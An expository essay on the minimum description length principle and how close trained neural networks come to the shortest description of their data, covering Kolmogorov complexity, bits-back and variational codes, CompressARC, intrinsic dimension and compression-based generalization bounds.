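# Do trained neural networks find the shortest description of their data?

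## Description length and the shortest description of a dataset

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation of a dataset is the one that lets someone write down the explanation and the data together in the fewest bits. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle in 1978, partly inspired by Andrei Kolmogorov's work on complexity in the 1960s.

A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to improve the network's predictions on a set of examples. Plain gradient descent does not penalize complicated weights, so a large network can reach perfect predictions on its examples either by memorizing the answers or by computing a rule that produces them. The rule often takes far fewer bits to describe. How close training comes to the shortest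 description depends partly on how description length is measured.

### A probability is a code length

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a dataset's labels to a receiver who already has the inputs, such as photographs without captions. The two agree on a code beforehand. The description length, or code length, of the labels is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit them without loss under that code.

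Code lengths correspond to probabilities. For example, the symbols a, b and c could have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver knows where each one ends without needing commas between codewords. The lengths are 1, 2 and 2 bits, and raising 2 to the minus length gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to one. By the Kraft inequality, the numbers 2^(−length) sum to at most one for any code of this type, so they behave as probabilities. Conversely, for any probability distribution P there is a code that uses −log2 P(x) bits, rounded up, for each outcome x. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence the most important observation of the tutorial. The rounding hardly matters, because it adds at most one bit in total when the sender designs one code for the whole sequence of labels.

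If a model gives the correct label probability p, the sender can transmit that label in −log2 p bits. A label takes one bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.015 bits at 0.99, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. With a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over K classes, every label takes log2 K bits, a baseline called the uniform code.

The standard training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p over the examples, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. An untrained network with ten classes has a loss near 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits per label, the same as a uniform code. A lower training loss therefore means a shorter message encoding the labels. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) also treats the loss as a message length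 in its formula for the code length of a network, but adds another term. The receiver needs the network to decode the labels, and the loss doesn't include the bits needed to send it.

### The MDL principle

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, considered a series of measurements over time. The number of digits needed to write down the series depends on the model, including its parameters, that one assumes produced it. Choosing the model that gives the shortest description therefore determines both the number of parameters and their values.

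The simplest version is the two-part code. The sender first transmits a hypothesis H and then the data D with the help of H, and the total is

L(H) + L(D | H).

The MDL solution is the hypothesis that makes this sum smallest, under a stated code. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all n points, so L(D | H) is almost zero, but the sender has to transmit n coefficients. A straight line needs only two coefficients but leaves large errors to transmit. The sum is usually smallest for a curve in between, which fits the points well but not perfectly. A network that memorizes its training labels is like the polynomial, because its loss is near zero only once its weights store the information about the labels.

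Everything here depends on the code for hypotheses, and this is the weak point of the two-part version. The same H can be long under one code and short under another. A sender could even assign the codeword "1" to the very dataset in hand, so the parties must fix the code before they see the data. Rissanen later developed codes that belong to a whole family of models and send no separate hypothesis, which removes much of the arbitrariness for a finite number of well-behaved parametric families. For neural networks the choice stays open. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that a two-part code for a network has to round the weights to some precision, and that the precision itself shifts the trade-off. (The prequential code, which sends each label using a model trained on the earlier ones, avoids sending weights at all.)

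Grünwald defends MDL's preference for simple models, often criticized because the world is complicated, as a strategy for small samples. He does not claim that simple models are more likely to be true. If the data come from an exponential curve and the candidates are polynomials, the degree that MDL selects keeps rising as data accumulate, and the fit approaches the true curve. But I find no reason in this argument to expect gradient descent to follow the same strategy.

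### Kolmogorov complexity

Allowing every code a computer can run avoids having to choose one. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which a one-line loop can print. A record of ten thousand fair coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record itself, because there are few short programs. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Strings with only statistical regularity fall in between, so ten thousand bits in which one in five is a 1, with no other structure, can be compressed to about 7,200 bits.

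K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Putting a Java compiler written in Lisp in front of the shortest Java program that prints x gives a Lisp program that also prints x. The Lisp program is longer by the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. The choice of language therefore matters little for long strings, but it may matter for short ones, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi call a bare statement such as "K(a) = b" not very meaningful.

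No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. However, the length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), and a file compressor such as gzip also gives one. A longer search may lower the bound, but in general nobody can tell whether the current bound is close to K(x).

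### The addition table modulo 97

Adding modulo 97 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and keeping the remainder after division by 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. Power and colleagues used tables of modular arithmetic like this in *Grokking* (2022), which studied networks that generalize long after they have fitted their training examples, and 97 is still a common choice of modulus. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 97.

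The addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. Each is one of 97 possible answers and costs log2 97 = 6.60 bits under the uniform code, so the table as a plain list takes about 62,100 bits. Here is a Python program that prints all of it:

`[print((a+b)%97) for a in range(97) for b in range(97)]`

It has 55 characters. At eight bits each that is 440 bits, about 1/140 of the list.

Networks usually see this task in a harder form, where each number is a separate symbol with nothing to indicate its size. If someone had also shuffled the names of the symbols, a short description would have to include the key to the shuffle. There are 97! possible keys, so specifying one takes about 505 bits. The total is under 1,000 bits, still far less than 62,100.

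The list and the program also differ when part of the table is missing. Half the table, a typical training set, takes about 31,000 bits as a list, while the rule stays the same length and also fills in the other half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of addition modulo 5, where a lookup table of three stored sums gives no answer for 2 + 4 and the rule gives 1. With very few examples, the list is shorter than the rule and is therefore the better description under MDL. If the rule takes 440 bits, this holds for up to 66 labels.

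The 440 bits count only the program, not the Python interpreter needed to run it. The whole table would fit in a file of under 8 kilobytes, and a compiler from one language to another can easily be bigger than that, so the invariance argument alone guarantees very little about a table of this size. The example works because ordinary programming languages all have addition and remainders built in, so the rule is short in any of them.

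### Three lengths

Shaw and colleagues formally define the three lengths needed to measure how far a network trained on the table is from the table's shortest description. Let X be the inputs, Y the labels, w a setting of the weights, and α(w) the probability that the chosen code assigns to w.

- The *achieved length* is what the code gives the trained network plus its errors: −log2 α(w) − log2 p(Y | X, w), with w the weights that training produced.
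- The *attainable length* is the smallest value of the same sum over all settings of the weights, whether or not training would ever reach them.
- The *program bound* is the smallest value of K(f) − log2 p(Y | X, f) over every computable function f that outputs label probabilities.

The achieved length is at least the attainable length, and the attainable length is at least the program bound, up to a constant. The gap is the difference between the achieved length and the program bound. It can arise because the achieved length exceeds the attainable length, because the attainable length exceeds the program bound, or both.

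If a network has 100,000 weights and a code uses 32 bits for each, the network's achieved length on the addition table is at least 3.2 million bits, about fifty times the length of the plain list. This doesn't show that the network memorized anything, because the code uses 3.2 million bits for every setting of the weights, including one that implements the rule perfectly. The attainable length is therefore just as large, and the excess comes entirely from the code. A code that uses fewer bits for repeated or coarsely rounded weights may have a much shorter attainable length. If the trained network still takes millions of bits under that code while another setting of the same weights takes a few thousand, training missed a short solution. The achieved length is millions of bits in both cases, so telling them apart requires the attainable length.

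Unfortunately the attainable length is a minimum over an enormous number of weight settings, and nobody can search them all. For a simple task a researcher can construct good weights by hand, and their length is an upper bound on it. Shaw and colleagues did this for parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s holds an odd number of 1s. Their hand-made weights cost about 870 bits, and a network that they trained from a random start to minimize the same code length ended at about 2.8 million, although both fitted the training set perfectly. In that case the code allowed a short solution and the optimizer didn't find it. (They also prove that for some codes the attainable length of a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, approaches the program bound as the network grows, up to a constant.)

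A short measured length is strong evidence because it comes with an actual description of that size, but a long one is weak evidence because a better code might shorten it. Short descriptions also yield guarantees about errors on new data. A code for weights describes the weights rather than the function they compute, so a network could give the right answer for all 9,409 sums and still have a long achieved length because its weights implement the rule in an untidy way. The quantity of interest is the effective description length, the number of bits needed to specify the network well enough to keep its performance. Nobody knows the program bound for photographs or English text, so the full gap can be measured only on tasks with a known short rule.

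### Real patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His examples are frames of 900 black or white dots that show five black bars under varying amounts of noise. The bit map sends each dot separately and takes 900 bits. With a quarter of the dots flipped, sending "bars, with these exceptions" and a ten-bit number for each exception takes over 2,250 bits, but a good code for the positions of the exceptions needs only about 730. The bars are therefore a real pattern even though the first code is longer than the bit map. Dennett also allowed two observers to find different and equally real patterns in the same noisy data, with no deeper fact to decide between them. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*,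 builds on this account. By Dennett's criterion, the addition table contains a pattern whatever a network learns from it. A network has learned a pattern in this sense if its weights and its remaining errors together take fewer bits than the plain list of labels, and a network that has only stored the list doesn't pass.

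## Describing a network by sending its weights

The plainest way to find out whether a network's weights and errors take fewer bits than the list of labels is to send the weights and count. In a two-part code for a network, the hypothesis is the list of weights θ. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on an architecture, which fixes how many weights there are and how they connect. The length is

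L(θ) − Σ log2 p_θ(y_i | x_i),

where L(θ) is the number of bits for the weights and the second term is the training loss in bits, added up over all labels y_i with their inputs x_i. If the network fits its training set almost perfectly, this term is close to zero and nearly the whole length is L(θ).

### Raw and compressed weights

Most software stores a weight as a 32-bit number. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, calculated how long this makes the description of the labels for two standard sets of training images, each with ten classes. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small color photographs, so their labels take 199 kbit and 166 kbit under the uniform code. A network with a million weights takes 32 Mbit, about 200 times the uniform code for CIFAR-10. Many image classifiers are larger, including one that reaches 92.9%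 test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and takes over 428 Mbit. At 32 bits each, about 5,200 weights use up the 166 kbit, so a larger network gives a longer description than the uniform code even if it predicts every label with certainty.

Engineers shrink networks to fit on phones by pruning, which deletes connections that contribute little, and by quantization, which rounds the remaining weights to a few distinct values. Blier and Ollivier took published sizes for networks compressed this way and found that they still exceeded the uniform code. The MNIST network took over 400 kbit, twice the uniform code, and the CIFAR-10 network took over 14 Mbit, 83 times the uniform code. Both figures are lower bounds because they count only the weights and not the bits for the labels.

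Still, the compressed networks are about a twentieth and a thirtieth of the raw lengths, with the same or slightly better accuracy, so most of the 32 bits per weight were unnecessary. A 32-bit code distinguishes 0.5000001 from 0.5000002 even when both give the same predictions. The sender would like to round each weight as coarsely as possible without hurting the predictions, but some weights can be rounded more than others. Rounding is also hard to combine with training, because the code length of a rounded weight changes in jumps and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

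### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) starts from a simple code in which the sender and receiver agree that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. Under this code, the number of bits needed to send a weight grows with its square, so minimizing the total length means minimizing the errors plus a penalty on the sum of squared weights. That penalty is weight decay, which practitioners already used because it improves predictions on new data. Hinton and van Camp therefore regarded weight decay as a crude form of minimum description length. But the code rounds every weight to the same fine tolerance, which they called "a terrible waste of bits".

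Their improvement was to replace each weight with a Gaussian distribution that has its own mean and its own variance. The network then has to predict well with weights drawn at random from these distributions. A noisy weight looks more expensive than a precise one, since it has two numbers instead of one. The bits-back argument shows that it is cheaper. Let P be the distribution that the two parties agreed on beforehand for a weight (the prior) and Q the distribution that training produced (the posterior). The transmission goes as follows:

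1. The sender trains the network and obtains Q for every weight.
2. The sender takes a string of random bits and uses it to pick a precise value w from Q, to within a very fine tolerance t. This uses up −log2 t − log2 Q(w) of the random bits.
3. The sender transmits w with the code that belongs to P, at a cost of −log2 t − log2 P(w) bits.
4. The sender transmits the labels, using the network with the weights just picked.
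5. The receiver decodes the weights and then the labels. The receiver now has everything the sender trained on, so the receiver runs the same learning algorithm and obtains the same Q.
6. From Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used in step 2.

The random bits could have been any message that the receiver wanted anyway, such as part of a compressed file. The receiver gets that message for free, so its length comes off the bill. The net cost of the weight is log2 Q(w) − log2 P(w), and the tolerance t cancels. Averaged over the values that the sender might pick, this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q:

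KL(Q‖P) = ∫ Q(w) log2 [Q(w) / P(w)] dw.

For two Gaussians with means μ_P and μ_Q and standard deviations σ_P and σ_Q, it comes to

log2(σ_P / σ_Q) + [σ_Q² − σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²] / (2 σ_P² ln 2).

For a weight whose prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and whose posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the first term is log2 10 = 3.32 bits and the second is −0.74/1.386 = −0.53 bits. The weight therefore adds about 2.8 bits to the description. If the tolerance is 0.0001, the sender transmits 14.8 bits on average and recovers 12.0. A tolerance ten thousand times finer would add 13.3 bits to both numbers, which would not change the difference.

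The number of bits needed to send a weight depends mostly on how precise the weight has to be. With a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same weight takes 6.1 bits, and with 0.5 it takes 0.6 bits. If the network doesn't need the weight, training can leave Q equal to P, and sending the weight takes no bits. A network with a million weights can therefore be sent in relatively few bits if most of the weights don't have to be precise.

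Adding the labels gives the variational code, whose length is

KL(Q‖P) + the average over Q of [−Σ log2 p_θ(y_i | x_i)],

where P and Q now cover all the weights together. More noise lowers the first term and usually raises the second, because noisy weights make worse predictions. Both terms change smoothly with the means and variances, so gradient descent can minimize the whole description length directly. Nobody has to transmit anything, since only the length matters.

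Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace bits-back coding to Chris Wallace, who presented it in 1990, and credit Hinton and van Camp with the name. Hinton and van Camp's exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. In 2011, *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* introduced a random sampling method that works for most architectures.

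A badly chosen prior makes every weight take many bits to send, so Hinton and van Camp let training adjust the prior's mean and variance as well. They did not count the bits needed to send those two numbers. They also suggested a prior made of several Gaussians. If some weights need to be near 1 and the rest near 0, a prior with one narrow peak at each value allows all of them to be sent in few bits, which no single Gaussian can do. Shaw and colleagues later built adaptive priors into their codes for Transformers.

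### The variational code on image labels

Blier and Ollivier used the variational code on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They gave each weight an independent Gaussian posterior and used a Gaussian prior, whose width they chose to give the shortest code. The table compares their results, in kbit, with the codes described above.

| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
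|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Pruned and quantized weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |

The paper's text and a second table differ from the last row, giving 24.1 kbit and 95.5% accuracy for MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy for CIFAR-10 with the same 89.0 kbit. Either way, the variational code takes about 0.4 bits per label on MNIST and about 1.8 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.32 for the uniform code. These lengths include the weights, so by Dennett's criterion both networks have found a real pattern in the labels. Sending the raw or compressed weights was not enough to establish this.

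However, the networks that compressed best were small and predicted poorly, reaching 61.6% or 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below the 93% from ordinary training. Some of the gap comes from how Blier and Ollivier tested and selected the networks. They predicted with one set of weights drawn at random from the posterior, because the code describes that network, whereas other researchers get better accuracy by predicting with the average weights. They also selected the networks by code length rather than accuracy. But the variational method should also have been able to encode a large, ordinarily trained network, using a narrow posterior around its weights, yet it produced smaller, less accurate networks.

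The result is more troubling because 22.2 and 89.0 kbit are not close to the shortest possible descriptions. The prequential code in the same paper needed 4.1 kbit on MNIST and 45.3 kbit on CIFAR-10. Variational training explicitly minimizes description length, yet its codes were about five times as long on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10 as a code built on networks trained without that objective.

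### Why a method built for short codes gives long ones

In Honkela and Valpola's analysis, bits-back with a fixed prior gives the shortest code when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. The length of this code is the Bayesian code length, −log2 of the labels' probability averaged over all weight settings under the prior. Any other Q lengthens the code by exactly the KL divergence between Q and the exact posterior. A variational code can therefore be long because Q is far from the exact posterior or because the Bayesian code length is itself long.

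Blier and Ollivier considered both explanations. The first was that gradient descent might have found poor means and variances even though better ones existed. This is quite plausible, since training missed a far shorter solution in the parity experiment of Shaw and colleagues, although that was a toy task with a different code.

The second candidate was that independent Gaussians might be the wrong shape. For example, suppose that the predictions depend only on the sum of two weights, each with a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the data constrain this sum to be close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The exact posterior is a long, thin ridge, because one weight can rise as long as the other falls by the same amount, and it takes about 5.9 bits. Independent noise can't follow the ridge, so both weights have to be precise, and the best pair of independent Gaussians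 takes about 10.8 bits. Encoding the labels also takes slightly more bits. A large network has many combinations of weights that can change together without affecting its output, and independent noise wastes bits on all of them. Distributions that capture these dependencies exist, but they require a lot of computation for large networks.

A third possibility was that the Bayesian code length is already longer than the prequential one, in which case no improvement in Q would help. Bayesian methods have a reputation for choosing models that are too simple when data are scarce, and the fact that small networks did best in these experiments is consistent with that.

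Blier and Ollivier did not expect the prior to matter much. They tried Gaussian priors of several widths, and another whose parameters were uncertain, with similar results. I think this is the weakest part of their diagnosis, because all these priors are Gaussian and none reflects which weights training tends to produce. Yang and colleagues proved in 2026 that prequential regret, the prequential length minus the length under the final network, is an upper bound on the description length of the weights. The bound holds when the code for the weights is based on the distribution over trained weights that the learning algorithm induces. This suggests that weights that take many bits to describe under a Gaussian prior could take few under a prior concentrated on the weights that training tends to produce. Such a prior is hard to write down, and the theorem doesn't supply one for MNIST.

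Researchers have kept using the variational code despite its poor results, mostly on small models, where these problems are milder. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) used it for small classifiers, with priors that encourage training to remove whole neurons, so the size of the remaining network is a second measure of complexity. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) used it to measure how complex a network must be to predict one variable from another, and described the variational code's excess over the Bayesian code length as the same KL divergence. Neither paper shows which explanation accounts for the long codes on images.

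### CompressARC

A description-length objective did much better on a set of visual puzzles. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, which trains a new network from scratch on each puzzle. Each puzzle, taken from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, shows a few pairs of colored input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "shift every object one pixel to the right". The solver then gets another input grid and two guesses at its output, and a guess counts only if every pixel is correct.

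The approach starts from an imaginary program that prints all the grids of a puzzle but may print anything in place of the missing one. The shortest such program would probably apply the hidden rule to the missing grid too, because an exception would take extra code. Nobody can search through all programs, so Liao and Gu used one fixed program with a few slots for numbers. The program draws random numbers z, feeds them through a neural network with about 76,000 weights, and gets a probability for every color at every pixel. It then draws the colors from those probabilities.

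Computers draw random numbers from a seed, a number that determines all the draws, so the sender can control the draws by choosing the seed. Suppose the program draws z from a standard Gaussian, but the puzzle needs a z that looks like a draw from some other Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The sender can try seeds one after another until a suitable z comes up. This takes roughly 2^KL attempts, where KL is the divergence between the two distributions in bits, so writing down the successful seed takes roughly KL bits. The cost is the same as in the bits-back argument, with no refund needed. A second seed corrects the colors, at a cost equal to the cross-entropy on the known grids. The total is therefore

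KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy on the known grids,

and gradient descent minimizes it over μ, Σ and the network's weights. The real search for seeds would take far too long, so CompressARC only uses the expected lengths. After 2,000 training steps, about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, the answers that the network produced most often become the two guesses.

CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles. For comparison, Liao and Gu trained an ordinary image network on one puzzle at a time, and it solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of description length, because the networks differ in architecture as well as objective. Liao and Gu designed CompressARC's layers by hand for this type of puzzle, using the training puzzles as a guide. Reordering the examples, swapping colors or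 rotating the grids changes the network's output in the corresponding way, so it uses no bits to learn those symmetries. CompressARC can extend lines and crop shapes, which Liao and Gu attribute to particular layers, but it can't rotate a shape or count.

In one puzzle the learned description is short enough to read. The grid consists of boxes separated by light blue lines, and the color of each box depends on its direction from the center. Training reduced the information in all but four components of z to zero. Together, those four held the positions of the dividing lines, a table matching colors to directions, and markers for the two colors with special roles. On some runs one of the four also fell to zero, and then CompressARC usually failed. Liao and Gu never saw a component recover after that. In this puzzle, at least, the first of Blier and Ollivier's explanations applies, because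 gradient descent discards information that the short solution needs and can't recover it.

CompressARC's objective doesn't count the bits needed to describe the weights. In a blog post also titled *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu derived a full code with noisy weights, a noisy input and corrections, but in practice they dropped the term for the weights, which they called "somewhat reckless". At 32 bits each, the 76,000 weights would take about 2.4 Mbit for every puzzle, while a 20 × 20 grid of ten colors takes about 1,300 bits as a plain list. The weights can therefore hold information about the puzzle that the objective doesn't count. Liao and Gu believe that this happened in a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape, where one component of z lost most of its information late in training and the answer stayed the same. They also multiplied the cross-entropy by a larger factor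 than a strict count of bits would use. So the 20% is evidence that penalizing information in the input helps a small network generalize from two or three examples, but it doesn't show that the network found a short total description.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, lists CompressARC as the third-place paper. ARC Prize gives its score as about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. Large pretrained models now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-1. In "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported 97.5% for that Anthropic model, and it has verified 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those models learned from enormous amounts of data before they saw a puzzle, whereas CompressARC had only the puzzle itself.

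## Parameter counts and the information the weights hold

The variational code with independent noise on each weight misses the savings that come from weights changing together without affecting the predictions. Under measures that capture these savings, a network's weights often hold hundreds of times less information than the parameter count suggests.

### Training in a random slice

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) begins with a toy problem that has 1,000 weights. The first hundred weights have to sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Because there are only ten sums to satisfy, the weights can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still solve the problem. If a network has D weights and its solutions form a set with s dimensions, the intrinsic dimension is D − s. Here it is 10, the number of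 sums that training has to get right.

Nobody can calculate s for a real network, but there is a way to estimate it. In three-dimensional space, a random straight line almost always hits a given plane and almost always misses another given line. More generally, a random flat slice with d dimensions almost always meets a flat set of solutions with s dimensions if d + s is at least D, and almost always misses it otherwise. A researcher can therefore try larger and larger slices until one of them contains a solution. Li and colleagues wrote the weights as

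θ = θ0 + Pz,

where θ0 is a random starting point, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training changes only z. Real networks never reach a loss of exactly zero, so Li and colleagues counted a network as a solution once it reached 90% of the accuracy of a good network trained in the ordinary way.

On MNIST, a network with 199,210 weights in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer needed only 750 numbers, its intrinsic dimension. LeNet, a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over the image), has 44,426 weights and needed 290. Li and colleagues varied the first network from one to five hidden layers and from 50 to 400 units per layer. The number of weights changed by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension changed by a factor of only 1.33. Almost every extra weight enlarged the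 set of solutions without adding to what training had to get right.

An accuracy of 90% is poor for MNIST, so a tiny ordinary network might also reach it with 750 weights. To check, Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks of random shapes. At most levels of accuracy, the smallest fully connected network still needed more weights than the random slice. The difference was smaller for convolutional networks, some of which used their weights almost as efficiently as the random slice.

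The results vary widely between tasks. Balancing a simulated pendulum took 4 numbers, teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 700, and playing the video game Pong from the screen took 6,000. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected network needed 9,000 and LeNet 2,900. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, a network with 1.2 million weights still hadn't reached the threshold with 500,000. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. A more modern network on CIFAR-10 reached LeNet's threshold with 1,000 to 2,000 numbers, but needed 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own, higher accuracy.

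The method can overstate the intrinsic dimension, because a slice may contain a solution that the optimizer doesn't reach. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured value depends on the optimizer, its settings and the loss that the researcher is willing to tolerate. The same paper compared random slices with pruning, and after some further training the pruned networks often reached a low loss with fewer remaining weights. However, a pruned network also needs a record of which weights survived, while a random slice needs only the seed that generated it. (At the low end, *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to solve differential equations reached their usual loss in a slice of just 10 dimensions, although more slowly.)

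Li and colleagues also used the measure on damaged data. When they scrambled the pixels of all images in the same way, the fully connected network still needed 750 numbers, because it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, while LeNet needed 1,400 instead of 290. When they replaced the labels with random ones, a fully connected network that had needed 750 numbers for the real labels needed 190,000 to get 90% of its training labels right. So networks with a low training loss on the same images can differ by a factor of about 250 in how many numbers training had to set.

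### From dimensions to bits

To transmit a network trained in a slice, the sender transmits the d numbers in z, and the receiver generates θ0 and P from a random seed. Blier and Ollivier used 32 bits for each number. LeNet's 290 dimensions on MNIST then take 9,280 bits, while the uniform code takes 199 kbit. Its 2,900 dimensions on CIFAR-10 take 92,800 bits, while the uniform code takes 166 kbit.

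These figures leave out the bits for the labels, and both networks make many mistakes. At 90% accuracy, a simple code that marks each wrong prediction and then gives the right digit takes 0.79 bits per label, or 47 kbit for MNIST. Adding this brings the total to 56 kbit, which is far shorter than the uniform code but more than twice as long as the variational code. A code that used the network's own probabilities would probably do better.

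The result looks worse for CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier list the network's accuracy as 70%, but LeNet reached only 58% in the experiments of Li and colleagues even with ordinary training, so the 90% threshold is about 52% accuracy. If the network does equally well on its training images, the simple code uses 126 kbit for the labels, and the total of 219 kbit is longer than the uniform code. The total would be shorter only if the labels took less than 1.5 bits each, which is difficult for a network that gets almost half of them wrong.

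As with ordinary weights, 32 bits per number is far too many. At that precision, the 190,000 numbers in z that stored random labels take 6.1 Mbit, about 37 times the length of a plain list of the 50,000 labels. The labels contain less than one bit for each number in z. Blier and Ollivier noted that choosing the precision well would shorten the code, but left this to future work.

### Short descriptions and errors on new data

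A short description also limits how many mistakes a network can make on examples it hasn't seen. Let R(h) be the error rate of a rule h on new examples, R̂(h) its error rate on n training examples drawn independently from the same source, and K the length of its description in bits, under a code fixed before anyone saw the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

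The proof relies on counting rules. For a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training error is too low by more than t to at most exp(−2nt²). But training picks its rule after looking at the data, and with enough candidates some rule will fit well by luck. This risk is limited among short rules, because at most 2^K rules can have descriptions of K bits or fewer. The proof therefore assigns each rule with a K-bit description a failure probability of δ · 2^(−K), and the Kraft inequality guarantees that these probabilities sum to at most δ. Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to δ · 2^(−K) and solving for t gives the square root. The extra 2 ln K accounts for telling the receiver where the description ends.

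With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a description of 10,000 bits adds about 0.26 to the training error. A million bits would add 2.6, which makes the bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 1. At 32 bits per weight, even a network with 10,000 weights gives a vacuous bound.

If a rule makes no mistakes on the training set, the square root disappears and the error is at most (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is 0.14 in the example above. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a proof in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. It uses the fact that a rule that is wrong with probability e gets n random examples right with probability at most exp(−en), and the counting is the same as before. For the 440-bit addition program, half the table guarantees an error below 7% on sums drawn at random from the whole table.

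The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source. Two rules of similar length can fit the same training data but disagree everywhere else, and the shorter one may be a shortcut. In that paper's experiments, language models that read their entire chain of reasoning did well on problems like those in training but failed on problems only slightly longer. Models that solved each subproblem without seeing the rest of the text stayed accurate.

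### Compressing networks until the bound means something

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of practical size by compressing trained networks with standard tools. The compressed ImageNet network took 358 KB, and the bound on its error was 96.5%. The paper describes its bounds as far from tight and estimates that a size of about 30 KB would have made them sharp.

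Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, combined random slices with careful rounding, as follows:

1. They trained a network in a random slice of d dimensions.
2. They rounded the d numbers to a few allowed values, typically 7 or 11, and continued training so that the network could adapt to the rounding and the allowed values could move.
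3. They encoded the rounded numbers with a code that gives the common values fewer bits.
4. They repeated this for various values of d and other settings, and kept the network with the best bound. Choosing among eight settings costs three bits, which they added to the description.

On MNIST the best slice had 1,000 dimensions and 7 allowed values, so each number took at most 2.8 bits. The list of allowed values and their frequencies takes fewer than 200 bits more, for a total of about 3,000 bits. (The bound that Lotfi and colleagues used is somewhat tighter than the formula above and also works with noisy weights, in which case the KL divergence of the variational code replaces K.)

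The table gives their results in KB of 8,192 bits. For comparison, they also ran the same steps with pruning in place of training in slices. FashionMNIST contains small images of clothing in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 contains color photos in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Size, random slice | Error bound | Size, pruned | Error bound | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 6.5 KB | 47.9% | 90% |
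| FashionMNIST | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 3.5 KB | 54.9% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 57.8 KB | 100% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 50.7 KB | 99.9% | 99% |

For ImageNet they brought the size down to 46 KB, but the bound only fell to about 94%.

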